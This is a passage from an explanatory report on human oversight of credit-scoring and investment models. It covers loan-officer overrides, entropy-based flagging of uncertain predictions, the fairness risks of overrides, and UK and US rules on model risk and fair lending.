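When staff do know something extra, the simpler display could do harm. Suppose an officer learns a fact about an applicant that halves the odds of repayment. An applicant with a score of 51% would then have about a 34% chance of repaying, while one with a score of 95% would still have about a 90% chance. At a 50% threshold, the officer should override the recommendation for the first applicant and follow it for the second, but the simpler display shows "above 50%" for both.

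### Investment advice

There is much less field evidence on investment. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to test whether customers benefit when investment advice comes from a human and an AI together rather than from an AI alone. This comparison does not test whether customers can tell when a particular piece of advice is wrong.

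Investment avoids the problem of missing outcomes. If a client rejects a recommendation to buy a listed fund, the fund's price remains public, so anyone can check later how it did. But luck makes a single result a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Suppose a recommended fund beats the client's own choice by an average of two percentage points a year, and the difference typically varies by 15 points in either direction. The recommendation will then turn out better in only about 55% of years. A client who overrode it and came out ahead has learned almost nothing about the adviser's skill. It would take more than 200 independent recommendations of this quality to distinguish that skill from chance with reasonable confidence.

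### Flagging only the uncertain applications

A lender could show its officers every prediction but add a warning only to the doubtful ones. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call this selective friction and compare it with selective abstention, in which the system withholds doubtful predictions. The paper, first circulated in 2025, is an analysis of British law, not an experiment.

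They measure uncertainty by entropy. If p is the estimated probability of default, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when the estimated risk is 50%. The lender picks a threshold, and every prediction with entropy at or above it gets a yellow flag. A threshold of 0.9 flags predictions with an estimated risk between about 32% and 68%.

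This works for the model that Sargeant and colleagues describe, which predicts whichever outcome is more likely and so switches from approval to refusal at a 50% risk. At a lender with a 10% cut-off, it would flag the wrong applicants. An applicant with a 10% risk is exactly on the borderline there but would get no flag, because the entropy is only 0.47, while an applicant with a 50% risk would be flagged even though the lender should clearly refuse. Such a lender should instead flag estimates close to its own cut-off.

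Once a flag appears, the lender can agree or disagree with either prediction:

| Scenario | Uncertain prediction | Lender's decision | Main danger | Repayment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High risk | Refuses | Lender defers to a biased model | No |
| 2 | Low risk | Refuses (high-side override) | Prejudice, or dislike of flagged cases | No |
| 3 | Low risk | Approves | Lender ignores the flag and the borrower defaults | Yes |
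| 4 | High risk | Approves (low-side override) | Lender favours people who are already advantaged | Yes |

Sargeant and colleagues find Scenario 2 the most troubling because the model would have approved the applicant, and the warning gives a prejudiced officer an excuse to refuse. A refused applicant also leaves no repayment record, so the lender can't easily discover mistaken refusals. Scenario 4 could in principle help people whom the model scores too low because it was trained on few applicants like them, but Sargeant and colleagues doubt that it does so systematically.

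Flagging uncertain predictions can disadvantage a group even if officers treat all flagged applicants alike. Predictions tend to be less certain for people from groups with little credit history. Suppose that, among applicants the model would approve, 30% of people from these groups are flagged, compared with 10% of everyone else. If officers refuse one in five flagged applicants in both groups, 6% of the first group lose a loan because of the flag, compared with 2% of the second.

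Sargeant and colleagues warn about biased overrides, citing research by Angelova and colleagues that they describe as finding that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour advantaged groups. That research appears to concern court decisions about defendants awaiting trial, since Dreyfuss and Hoong cite the same paper for its pretrial risk scores. The warning may well apply to lenders too, but this is an analogy, not evidence from lending.

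Sargeant and colleagues nevertheless prefer flagging predictions to withholding them. Under Britain's Equality Act, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Withholding predictions sends more applicants from under-represented groups into manual review, which is slower and depends more on the individual officer. A flag keeps everyone in the same process. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether flags also lead to better decisions.

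Since a reform in 2025, British data law has given people subject to a fully automated decision rights such as contesting it, but these safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved. A lender might therefore try to avoid them by adding an officer who approves whatever the screen shows. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, and why the officer agreed or disagreed, whereas ordinary reason codes cover only disagreements.

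### American rules on models and fair lending

From 2011, the model risk guidance known as SR 11-7 called for American banks to examine why staff overrode a model and how the overrides performed. It treated frequent or consistently successful overrides as a sign that the model might need revision. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

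The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reports that it sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI. It would therefore not cover a chatbot that drafts loan recommendations. KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors will still criticise a bank if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

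The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, among other grounds. The ban covers a loan officer's overrides as well as the model's scores. An officer who makes exceptions for white applicants below the cut-off but not for equally qualified Black applicants breaks the law. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) described a general consensus at the time that the Act also covered neutral policies with unjustified unequal effects, although the Supreme Court had not ruled on this.

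Lenders often lack the data to check overrides for such patterns. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, outside mortgage lending, the rules generally barred lenders from asking applicants about race or sex. The rules made an exception for lenders testing their own compliance, but few used it. A bank could therefore log every override with its reason and still not know whether its high-side refusals fell mainly on one group.
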